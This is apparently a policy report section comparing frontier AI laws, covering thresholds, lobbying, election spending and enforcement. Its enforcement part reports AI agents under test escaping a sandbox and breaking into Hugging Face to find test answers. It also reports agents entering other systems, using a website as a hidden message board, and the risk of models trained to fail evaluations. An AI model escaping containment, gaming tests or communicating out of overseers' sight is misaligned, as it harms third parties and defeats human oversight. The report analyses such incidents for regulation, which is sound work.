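If one of these models exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the EU duties apply even if the developer gives it away, and the European Commission can count a free download as placing it on the market. Alibaba would easily exceed the revenue threshold in the American state laws, while DeepSeek publishes no accounts. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists tests that outsiders can verify as one aim of the department's review of SB 53's definitions. Outsiders cannot easily verify either training compute or a private company's revenue.

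### What the thresholds miss

None of the thresholds includes the computation that models such as OpenAI's o1-mini use while answering. The European Commission tries to count all computation that adds to a model's abilities before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even samples the developer discards.

The Commission makes an exception for distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. The developer need not count the computation that trained the larger model. Suppose Birk uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to distill its 2 × 10^26 FLOP model into a smaller one. The small model is below the EU's threshold, although it may have absorbed much of what the large one learned. In California, Birk would remain a frontier developer because it trained the large model, but it would not have to publish a transparency report on the small one.

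The laws disagree about when a company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes responsible for it. The EU's one-third test almost never makes the modifier responsible, while South Korea's draft notice could make it responsible for the whole model. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the 10^26 threshold. This suggests that only the company's own computation counts, but a stricter regulator could add the original developer's.

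**More efficient training.** Better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computation each year. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* warned in February 2025 that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining the EU's threshold. A fixed threshold therefore misses a growing number of capable models. Because budgets are growing too, it also starts to cover unremarkable models such as Arden's. Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly because small models might be dangerous, and his objection grows stronger over time.

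The June draft in Congress would have placed no frontier duties on a company that earned less than $50 million a year, even if it had raised billions from investors. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder whose new company, Safe Superintelligence, has been valued at $32 billion. If the company trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, the state laws would require it to report releases and incidents, but it would not need a safety framework while its revenue stayed below $500 million.

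### Updating, designation and spending tests

Legislators can let officials change a threshold. The European Commission must raise or lower the EU threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recommends considering a similar arrangement for the United States, in which Congress writes a basic definition and an agency keeps a more technical one up to date. California's legislature kept the power to change the state's threshold.

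The FRONTIER Act allows officials to raise the thresholds but not to lower them. The same section of the U.S. House text requires the under secretary to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" when setting them, although more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* recommends that the sponsors reverse the raise-only rule.

The Commission can designate models that fall below the threshold, such as Birk's small distilled one, but it might notice them only after their release. The provider of an open-weight model cannot take back downloaded copies, so the new duties would come too late to prevent their misuse. Designation works better for models sold as an online service, which the provider can still change or withdraw.

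The FRONTIER Act addresses the revenue problem by counting spending. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Franklin valued this test because it would spare smaller innovators. It also brings in companies with modest sales and very large budgets, such as Birk. But a developer must meet both the spending test and the revenue test to count as large. Safe Superintelligence could spend $3 billion on a frontier model and still not be required to have a safety framework if it had sold almost nothing. Congress could close this gap by removing the $50 million revenue condition.

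Spending figures also depend on accounting. Ball, who criticised compute thresholds with Ramakrishnan, wrote a draft statute that counts only spending recognised under standard accounting rules and mostly attributable to frontier AI research. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on any AI development, however the company books it, so the total is harder to reduce through accounting choices. A carmaker with a large AI budget would still have no duties unless it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The bill counts spending on security and evaluation, so a company close to $1 billion could enter the heavier tier by spending more on safety, though few companies will be that close.

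### Does a frontier-only statute make the line easier to draw?

The evidence suggests that legislators can set narrow thresholds in both broad and frontier-only laws. Connecticut's SB 5, which Mondaq (2026) calls uniquely broad among state AI laws, has the same two thresholds as SB 53. The EU's threshold is the most adaptable, and it is part of a law that also covers toys and CV-sorting software. Legislators changed it from 10^26 to 10^25 in the last days of negotiation without rewriting the rest of the Act.

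Connecticut is weaker evidence than the EU because its drafters took their figures from a frontier-only statute and left "frontier model" undefined. American frontier-only bills have also prompted more thorough debate about monetary thresholds. SB 1047 used the cost of training, the first RAISE Act used the cost of computing power, SB 53 used revenue, and the FRONTIER Act used both revenue and spending. The threshold in a frontier-only bill determines whether a company has any duties at all, so more people have reason to argue over it. Few witnesses in Connecticut discussed the threshold there.

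An adaptable threshold needs officials who can hear objections, judge a model's abilities and publish guidance. The European Commission has such an office, but Congress could give the same powers to its proposed under secretary in a frontier-only bill. As in South Korea, a broad law that gives officials discretion can still cover no one.

A badly placed threshold matters somewhat less under a broad law. If the Commission accepted Arden's objection, Arden would still have to document its model and show the AI Office its test results on request. Under SB 53, a company that stops training at 9 × 10^25 FLOP does not have to give California such documentation, however capable its model is.

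## Who opposed these laws, and how widely the costs fall

The thresholds determine which companies bear a law's costs, and those companies have the most reason to fight it. The American political scientist James Q. Wilson built a theory of regulatory politics on this observation. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he explored it in the last chapter of *Political Organizations* and developed it in a 1980 collection of studies of government agencies. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) explains that Wilson sorted regulation by whether its costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many, and that each combination produces a different kind of politics.

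| Who pays | Who benefits | Wilson's term | An example from AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Safety duties for frontier developers |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | A notice to every job applicant |
| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | Copyright duties that pit model developers against publishers |
| Many | A few | Client politics | Public subsidies for AI companies |

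Opponents of a law have an advantage when a few people pay for it and the benefits are spread among many. Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, uses clean air as his example. Each citizen gains only a little from it, so few people organise to demand it, but the few companies that would pay are already organised. A frontier-only statute should therefore face a handful of rich, determined opponents, and it needs a stubborn sponsor like California's Scott Wiener to make progress.

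A horizontal law spreads its costs over employers, banks, hospitals and software firms. Wilson's theory implies weak opposition if each pays very little, but if the costs are large enough to notice, the law will have opponents in every legislator's district, many of them members of associations that already employ lobbyists.

### Employers, banks and hospitals

Colorado's 2024 act attracted exactly this kind of opposition, although legislators passed it only four weeks after its introduction. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the lobbying disclosures, in which each client's lobbyists registered a position on the bill. These are some of the final positions:

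| Position | Clients |
|---|---|
| Opposing | US Chamber of Commerce; the Denver Metro, South Metro Denver and Westminster chambers; Consumer Technology Association |
| Seeking amendments | Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, Uber; associations of bankers, hospitals, mortgage lenders and estate agents; United Airlines and Frontier Airlines; ACLU of Colorado |
| Monitoring | TikTok, Tesla, DoorDash; several universities; an association of landscapers |
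| Supporting | Consumer Reports |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not appear in the disclosures, even though the bill originally had a section on general-purpose models. The software companies that do appear were concerned about other products. BSA, which sent legislators its own recommendations, had members including Workday, Oracle and Salesforce, which sell software that other businesses use to manage staff or customers. In Europe, too, most of the companies that asked in 2025 for a pause of the AI Act used AI but did not build large models.

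Colorado's AFL-CIO federation, a Teamsters local and the teachers' union AFT Colorado all registered opposition to the state's bill in April, but had dropped it by 8 May, after several rounds of amendments. The disclosures do not include their reasons. News From The States reports that labour organisations came to see the act as an important consumer protection.

Most business clients asked for changes to the bill rather than trying to defeat it, a sensible choice when a bill is likely to pass. They kept lobbying after Governor Polis signed it, and CCIA registered its opposition a week later. Polis later convened a working group that included industry, consumer advocates and hospitals, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

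The Colorado Chamber of Commerce had recommended creating the group, Colorado Newsline reports, and the Chamber's president sat on it. The replacement bill copied the group's draft almost word for word. The main change was that the sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, cut the time companies get to fix a violation from 90 days to 60, calling the longer period a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Hospitals, insurers and lenders had asked for amendments in 2024, and all received special treatment in the 2026 law.

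Similar groups, from restaurants to banks, objected to Connecticut's SB 5, and James Maroney, the bill's author, answered most of them by reducing what each organisation had to do. A restaurant that faced a duty of care and a yearly impact assessment under SB 2 now has to give applicants a notice.

### Two California bills in one session

California is the best test of Wilson's theory, because in 2024 its legislature considered a frontier-only bill and a broad one in the same session. Wiener's SB 1047 covered the largest models. A bill by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan would have made discriminatory AI illegal in housing, finance, insurance, health care and other sectors.

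Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against both Bauer-Kahan's bill and Wiener's SB 1047, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*, but Bauer-Kahan's bill also drew opposition that Wiener's did not. A Senate committee cut her bill back to employment and she withdrew it, while SB 1047 reached the governor. The bill with fewer opponents therefore got further in the legislature, as the theory predicts. The comparison is imperfect because two state agencies were already writing rules on discrimination in hiring, which made it easier for legislators to drop her bill.

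SB 1047 had more opponents than its narrow scope suggests. The Nation reported in August 2024 that the bill had passed the state Senate almost unopposed before the campaign against it grew. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* cites a committee analysis in which Google opposed the bill unless amended, IBM opposed it outright and Meta had "concerns". Apple and Amazon belonged to trade groups that lobbied against it. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), long letters from Meta, Microsoft and Google barely mentioned the bill's whistleblower protections, so the companies probably objected to the safety duties and the liability.

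The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which would not have had to comply with SB 1047, led what The American Prospect calls "an all-out campaign" against the bill. Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, said on a podcast that the bill would set a precedent for other states, Pluribus News reported. Fortune (2024) also lists start-ups, open-source organisations and the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun among the critics. Supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the youth group Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety.

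Very few start-ups spend $100 million training a model, so hardly any of these critics would have had duties under the bill. But many build on free models published by larger companies such as Meta, which might have stopped releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz also owned part of OpenAI. DeLong notes that another scholar, Peter Schuck, asked what happens under Wilson's theory when nobody knows how the costs will be distributed. The opposition to SB 1047 suggests that people also organise when they only fear the costs.

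### Why frontier developers disagreed

The companies that SB 1047 would have regulated disagreed about it. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, xAI supported it, and Anthropic backed it after legislators adopted some of its suggestions, according to *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, describes Anthropic's support as tentative. Two years after the debate over SB 1047, xAI sued to stop Colorado's broad act, apparently objecting less to being regulated than to rules about its models' output.

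Anthropic later supported SB 53, which largely matched its own practices. Supporters of SB 53 answered the start-ups that had opposed SB 1047 by telling the California Legislature that the new bill covered only "well-resourced" companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

OpenAI preferred that the federal government lead on AI regulation. It had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with links to the Democratic Party, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, doubted that OpenAI had any principles for a federal law and suspected that its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down".

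Developers have a reason to accept some duties in the hope of getting a uniform federal rule. Large technology firms have increased their lobbying for preemption as the states pass more laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), and Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom warned in May that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits. The trade group NetChoice generally supported the June draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime", Roll Call reported. Anthropic's October proposal to Congress would also override some state laws. The company disagrees with its rivals mainly about how much a federal law should require in exchange.

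Illinois's audit law passed almost unopposed, so if any developer tried to stop it, the votes show no trace of the effort.

### Money in the 2026 elections

In August 2025, a month before Newsom signed SB 53, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The network favours light federal regulation, and its donors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, followed within months. It supports stricter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

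Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake, which spent heavily in 2024 to punish hostile candidates and reward friendly ones. It targeted Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million on his Democratic primary, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. Rogelberg, who seems to include more groups, gives $19 million spent for Bores and $8 million against him.

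Bores lost in June 2026, but the result did Leading the Future little good because the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Lasher also had $10 million in help from former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that spending like Leading the Future's is partly a signal to other politicians. If so, it warned legislators that they could face an $8 million fight for writing a frontier law.

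Anthropic had also given $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind that network. Sledge reports that the company gave the money on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million in the second quarter to a super PAC that backed Bores. The nonprofit could have done this without breaking the condition, because it can raise money elsewhere, but a restricted gift still frees other money for campaigning. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to the network's main super PAC, although OpenAI's president had helped finance the opposing side.

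Anthropic's role does not fit Wilson's theory neatly, because the theory predicts that a company will oppose a law when it bears the costs. But the law cost Anthropic little, and the company benefited from the duties placed on its rivals. The Bores race had rich companies and donors on both sides, so it looked more like what Wilson called interest-group politics.

By the November elections, Public First said it had spent more than $63 million, and Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, including Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's 2024 act. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, but many were in safe seats, and Sledge found that only 5% of direct AI spending went to contested general election races.

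Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested over the Bores race. In October the investor Ron Conway, the only named Democrat among the group's donors, said he would not give again. The group spent over $2 million on Florida's governor-elect, Byron Donalds, who then backed state AI regulation.

The break-in at Hugging Face was probably only a minor cause of these changes. Sledge's sources blame anger about data centres and jobs, and Brockman's employees were reacting to a primary in June. The incidents had a clearer effect on the debate in Washington. Caleb Knapp of the advocacy group Secure AI Now cited the Hugging Face attack when he praised the FRONTIER Act, according to Capitol Releases. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argued that events of the previous few weeks had strengthened the case for federal outside evaluation.

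### Opponents who wanted more regulation

Unions, consumer groups and safety groups also fought the federal draft, mostly because it would have displaced state laws. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union gave it a joint "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry, the Washington Examiner reported. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft gave up child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws for nothing in return. Some conservatives also opposed displacing state laws, including Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who called preemption a "non-starter".

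Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a safety-minded advocacy group, ran advertisements in Lori Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, also co-founded Public First. When the sponsors narrowed the draft to the FRONTIER Act, Carson welcomed the changes in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Like the verification institute AVERI, he objected to the timing of preemption, and ARI also criticised the missing whistleblower protection. Carson had three further complaints:

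- preemption would never expire;
- loosely drafted language might displace state laws that protect patients and consumers;
- developers would decide for themselves whether a risky model's benefits justified its release.

Carson credited the bill's emergency powers, but the last point concerns a real gap before an emergency begins. Encode, another safety group, also called the bill a step in the right direction but said important issues remained.

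In Wilson's terms, preemption spreads the costs of a frontier law beyond a few companies, because state legislators lose power and their constituents may lose protection.

### Where the prediction fails

SB 1047 covered very few companies and still failed, while SB 5 covered thousands of employers and passed easily. These cases contradict the simple prediction that fewer targets make a law easier to pass. Wilson's full theory fits both better because it also accounts for how much each target has to lose.

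Under SB 1047, a developer could have faced lawsuits for damages and a ban on releasing a model that cost $100 million to build. Companies with that much at stake would fight hard, and after both houses passed the bill, they had only Governor Newsom left to persuade. His stated objections were about the bill's design, but the campaign made a veto politically easier, since several members of Congress from his own party had also publicly opposed the bill. The same companies had far less to lose under SB 53.

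SB 5 imposed small costs on each employer, and its rules on companion chatbots gave legislators a popular reason to vote yes. This is what Wilson called majoritarian politics, in which few groups have enough at stake to organise a serious fight. His theory does not fully explain the outcome in Connecticut, because the governor's change of position probably mattered more than the bill's lower costs. Wilson himself saw little use in a single explanation of regulatory politics.

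Broad opposition also lasts longer. Colorado's business groups lost the vote in 2024, then kept opposing the act for two years until it was repealed. The hiring rules in Connecticut's SB 5 do not start until October 2027, so employers there have a full legislative session to ask for changes first.

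## Who enforces the duties, and what enforcement has shown

How hard a company fights a law depends partly on who enforces it and what powers they have. In the EU, the officials who enforce the frontier rules can examine a model themselves. The American states rely mostly on attorneys general, and the new laws don't give them that power. The table also includes Colorado, whose attorney general enforces a broad AI law with no frontier rules.

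| Law | Enforcer | Staff or money | How officials can check a model | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office; national authorities for most other AI systems | 145 staff, 38 of them in the AI safety team | Demand documents; test the model, including its weights | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | Under 30 billion won (about $20 million) planned for all AI safety and trust work in 2027 | Companies submit their risk-management results | Corrective orders |
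| California | Office of Emergency Services takes reports; attorney general seeks penalties | Existing agencies | Company reports, whistleblowers | No rule against a risky release |
| New York, from 2027 | Attorney general; new office in the Department of Financial Services | New office | Company reports, under rules the office can write | No rule against a risky release |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Attorney general | Existing agency | Company reports; yearly outside audits from 2028 | No rule against a risky release |
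| Connecticut | Attorney general | Existing agency | None; employees' reports go to the company's directors | No rule against a risky release |
| Colorado | Attorney general | 0.4 of an employee for the 2026 act | No frontier rules | No frontier rules |

The AI Office has the most specialised staff of these bodies, but the staff is small. In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that 34 people worked on the office's regulation and compliance team and another 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups urging the Commission to use its powers early, said about 35 people worked on enforcement. She may not have counted the safety team.

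The Commission has proposed 38 more posts in the 2027 EU budget. It estimates that the AI Omnibus, which made the AI Office responsible for many more AI products, requires 53 people, with 15 moved from other work and the other 38 newly recruited. If these are the same 38 posts, the new recruits will spend much of their time on chatbots and online platforms instead of frontier models.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts that advises the office and national authorities, and names the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as the office's lead scientific adviser. The office has also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other providers' models. According to the notice, effective enforcement also depends on member states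 properly designating and funding their national authorities. The frontier rules mostly avoid this problem because a single office in Brussels supervises every provider.

### How the AI Office can examine a model

Talvik, the invented developer that followed the EU's code of practice, put its model in tier 2 for biological weapons. Suppose the AI Office suspects the model belongs in tier 3, the tier at which Talvik has promised not to release it. The office would first ask for documents. If they were not enough, it could evaluate the model.

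The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets the rules for evaluating AI models. The Commission must specify what access it wants and by when, and under the European Commission's *Article 92* it must give its reasons and warn of the fines for refusing. It can request access to the source code, the weights and the servers that host the model. Its testers may inspect and change the state of the system while interacting with the model. With the weights, they could try to remove the refusals that hide what the model knows about pathogens.

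The Commission can make Talvik switch off any logging that would show what the testers did. Otherwise, a developer could see the test questions and train the model to fail them without removing its underlying ability.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. Before appointing one, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, staff or resources with a developer, or has had a contract with one in the previous 12 months. The code of practice lets Talvik choose its own outside evaluators, so the appointed experts give the Commission a second opinion from people Talvik did not pick.

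To impose a fine, the Commission opens proceedings, sends Talvik its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply. It normally has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest, it can act before opening proceedings. It could keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding that the provider had broken the Act.

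An order that covers only the market might not stop a company from running a model internally, which is how the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began. The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, expressly covers internal use.

Until August the Commission depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI had offered access while Anthropic faced pressure to do the same for its Mythos model. Anthropic later let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, analyse Mythos. EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that in late July the Commission was still negotiating the terms of its own tests. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president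 for technology, had said access would become mandatory where necessary once the Commission's powers took effect.

### What a breach can cost

The largest possible fine depends far more on which law applies than on how serious the breach is. The table shows each maximum for a developer with about $500 million in annual revenue and for Calder, the invented developer with $5 billion.

| Law | Maximum | Share of $500 million | Share of $5 billion |
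|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | $1,000 per violation | 0.0002% | 0.00002% |
| South Korea | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 0.004% | 0.0004% |
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| New York and Illinois | $3 million for a repeat violation | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Slightly over 3% | 3% |

For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the EU's maximum fine is €15 million, because 3% of that revenue is slightly less. For Calder, the maximum is $150 million. California's attorney general could count several violations separately, but would need 150 of them at the full $1 million each to reach that amount. The state fines therefore matter least to the richest developers, which also have the most capable models.

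South Korea's fine is smaller still in practice, because a company pays it only after ignoring a corrective order.

Under the EU Act, a developer also risks the maximum 3% fine if it ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation, according to Mondaq. Without that rule, a company might accept a small fine to hide a serious breach. The American states cannot threaten a developer with the loss of its market, so the closest they can come is to embarrass it with a public lawsuit.

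### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers three weeks after receiving them. It sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, a Commission spokesman told Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

Sources differ on the date of the requests. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives Monday 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The Commission's statements rule out the later date. Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, an interview published on 26 August, that the Commission had used its powers "this week", and the spokesman confirmed the requests the same day. The 29 August date probably comes from a LinkedIn post Virkkunen wrote that weekend,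 quoted in Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in their dealings with the office, is also well placed to know the date.

It is less clear whether the companies had to answer. Mätzler says the letters were titled "Simple request for information", whereas Mondaq calls them legally binding. Mondaq explains that a company may ignore a simple request about chatbots and other AI systems that the office supervises, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. Requests to model providers fall under a different article, and the Act allows fines for ignoring them. According to Euractiv, the Commission sends a second request before it fines a company for not replying. Virkkunen also described the requests to several Chinese companies as binding, according to *KI-Angriffe*, a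 report on her October interview with the German news agency dpa. The letters were therefore probably simple requests in form, but a model provider could not safely ignore one.

The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to all of them, because it had already been in close contact with some for months. It asked:

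- how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, including through physical security;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The copyright questions went to more companies. Over 30 developers had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Most of the office's first formal letters were therefore about a duty unrelated to catastrophic risk. Those breaches were easy to find because anyone can see whether a company has published a summary, while judging its defences against theft takes an expert.

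### The attack on Hugging Face under each law

The attack of July 2026 came a few weeks before these requests and shows how each set of rules applies to the same facts. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* dates its start to 9 July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models found an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages to the test environment, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to find the test's answers. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. According to EFE, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block high-risk behaviour to measure the models' full abilities.

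Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. A setup error had given the models internet access, and they got in through weak passwords or points that required no login.

| Law | Were reporting rules in force in July 2026? | Would the Hugging Face attack have counted? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes; the code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
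| California | Yes | Only if the models deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk |
| South Korea | Safety duty in force, but the reporting notice was still a draft | Perhaps, within 24 hours, but the government said no model qualified |
| New York and Illinois | No | Doubtful if their definitions work like California's |
| Connecticut | No | No duty to tell the state |
| Colorado | No frontier rules | No |

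OpenAI did report the attack to the EU. On 23 July the Commission's digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed the notification and praised the company's cooperation. A week later, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Whether OpenAI met the code's five-day deadline depends on when it learned that its own agents were responsible.

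People outside the state government cannot easily tell whether OpenAI also reported to California, because the state's first incident report is not due until 2027 and will name no companies. The attorney general had apparently brought no public case under SB 53 by early December. He would have had trouble bringing one over this attack because the law defines an incident narrowly.

The Commission's tone was friendly at first, but by October the AI Office had judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered to be insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen named both companies in the dpa interview. She told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the office was asking, among other things, whether developers ran models in environments the models could not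 break out of. The panel held this special meeting to discuss loss of control, recursive self-improvement and how far people can still monitor new models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. The monitoring question is more useful than another account of what happened in July, because a developer that cannot see what its agents are doing would struggle to report the next incident.

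Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies for December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Five months after the attack, no authority had publicly found that either company had broken an AI law.

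Lawyers quoted in the coverage doubt that the AI Act applies to the attack, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But Hardwareluxx reports that a Commission official said the Act could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the incidents showed a failure to assess risk during internal research.

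The Commission's position looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which EFE distinguishes from the unreleased model. If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol, it owed duties on the model even if its own staff were testing it. An attack by an unreleased model alone would be a harder case. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. By contrast, SB 53 expressly covers models used inside a company but counts few incidents unless someone is hurt.

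The EU's definition also gives developers room not to report incidents. In September, independent security researchers revealed that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson said the company had filed no formal report (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

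The Act requires reports of "serious" incidents but does not make clear how serious they must be. Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads the word narrowly, because the company reported only the worst of the three incidents. That reading may be legally correct, since neither an attempted break-in nor a hijacked message board is obviously a serious breach under the code. But a regulator that hears only about successful attacks will miss the warnings that come before them. Earlier that month, the Commission had urged developers to take incident reporting seriously, but it did not change the rule.

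Most of the developers that the Commission would investigate are American. Soares reported in July that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. Bloomberg wrote that formal AI cases could increase the tension. California's attorney general does not face a trade dispute when he sues OpenAI, though he has to consider one of the state's major industries. Touzet expected the first three to six months of EU enforcement to set the tone for years, which is why campaigners wanted the Commission to start early. In November several groups asked EU leaders to follow the requests with every step the Act allows, up to fines and removal from the market.

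### Does a specialist do better?

Supporters of frontier-only laws argue that a regulator with one subject will do better than one with many. The first months of enforcement partly support this claim. Officials with technical staff knew to ask OpenAI about containment and monitoring and could tell that its first documents were inadequate. California's Office of Emergency Services handles every kind of disaster, and SB 53 has it receive reports but gives it no power like the AI Office's to demand more.

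However, the AI Office enforces a broad AI law, so it is not the specialist that supporters of frontier-only laws describe. Since August it has also enforced bans on manipulative AI and labelling rules for many products. It still pursued the Hugging Face attack, while California, which has a frontier-only statute in force, has not visibly responded to it. The difference probably has more to do with the wording of the incident rules and the office's powers than with how many other subjects the office handles.

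Having to promote AI as well as regulate it does not always prevent a regulator from enforcing its rules. South Korea's science ministry has both duties and declared that no model met its own criteria, but the European Commission promotes AI too. According to Uuk, the AI Board's November meeting covered the industrial uptake of AI as well as market surveillance and prohibited practices. The Commission also had less freedom than the Korean ministry to decide that no model qualified.

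The extra work may still strain the office's staff. Sending a request takes few specialists, but deciding whether a developer's test environment is secure takes many, as would evaluating a model's weights. The office's 38 safety staff would have to do this for OpenAI and Anthropic at once while the compliance team pursued more than 30 companies about copyright. By December, according to the Commission, the office had only asked the two developers questions.

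New York will be a closer test of the claim from January 2027, when its new office starts supervising frontier developers within a department that already oversees banks and insurers. The New York office will deal with many of the same companies as the AI Office, and a developer might have to report a serious incident to both.
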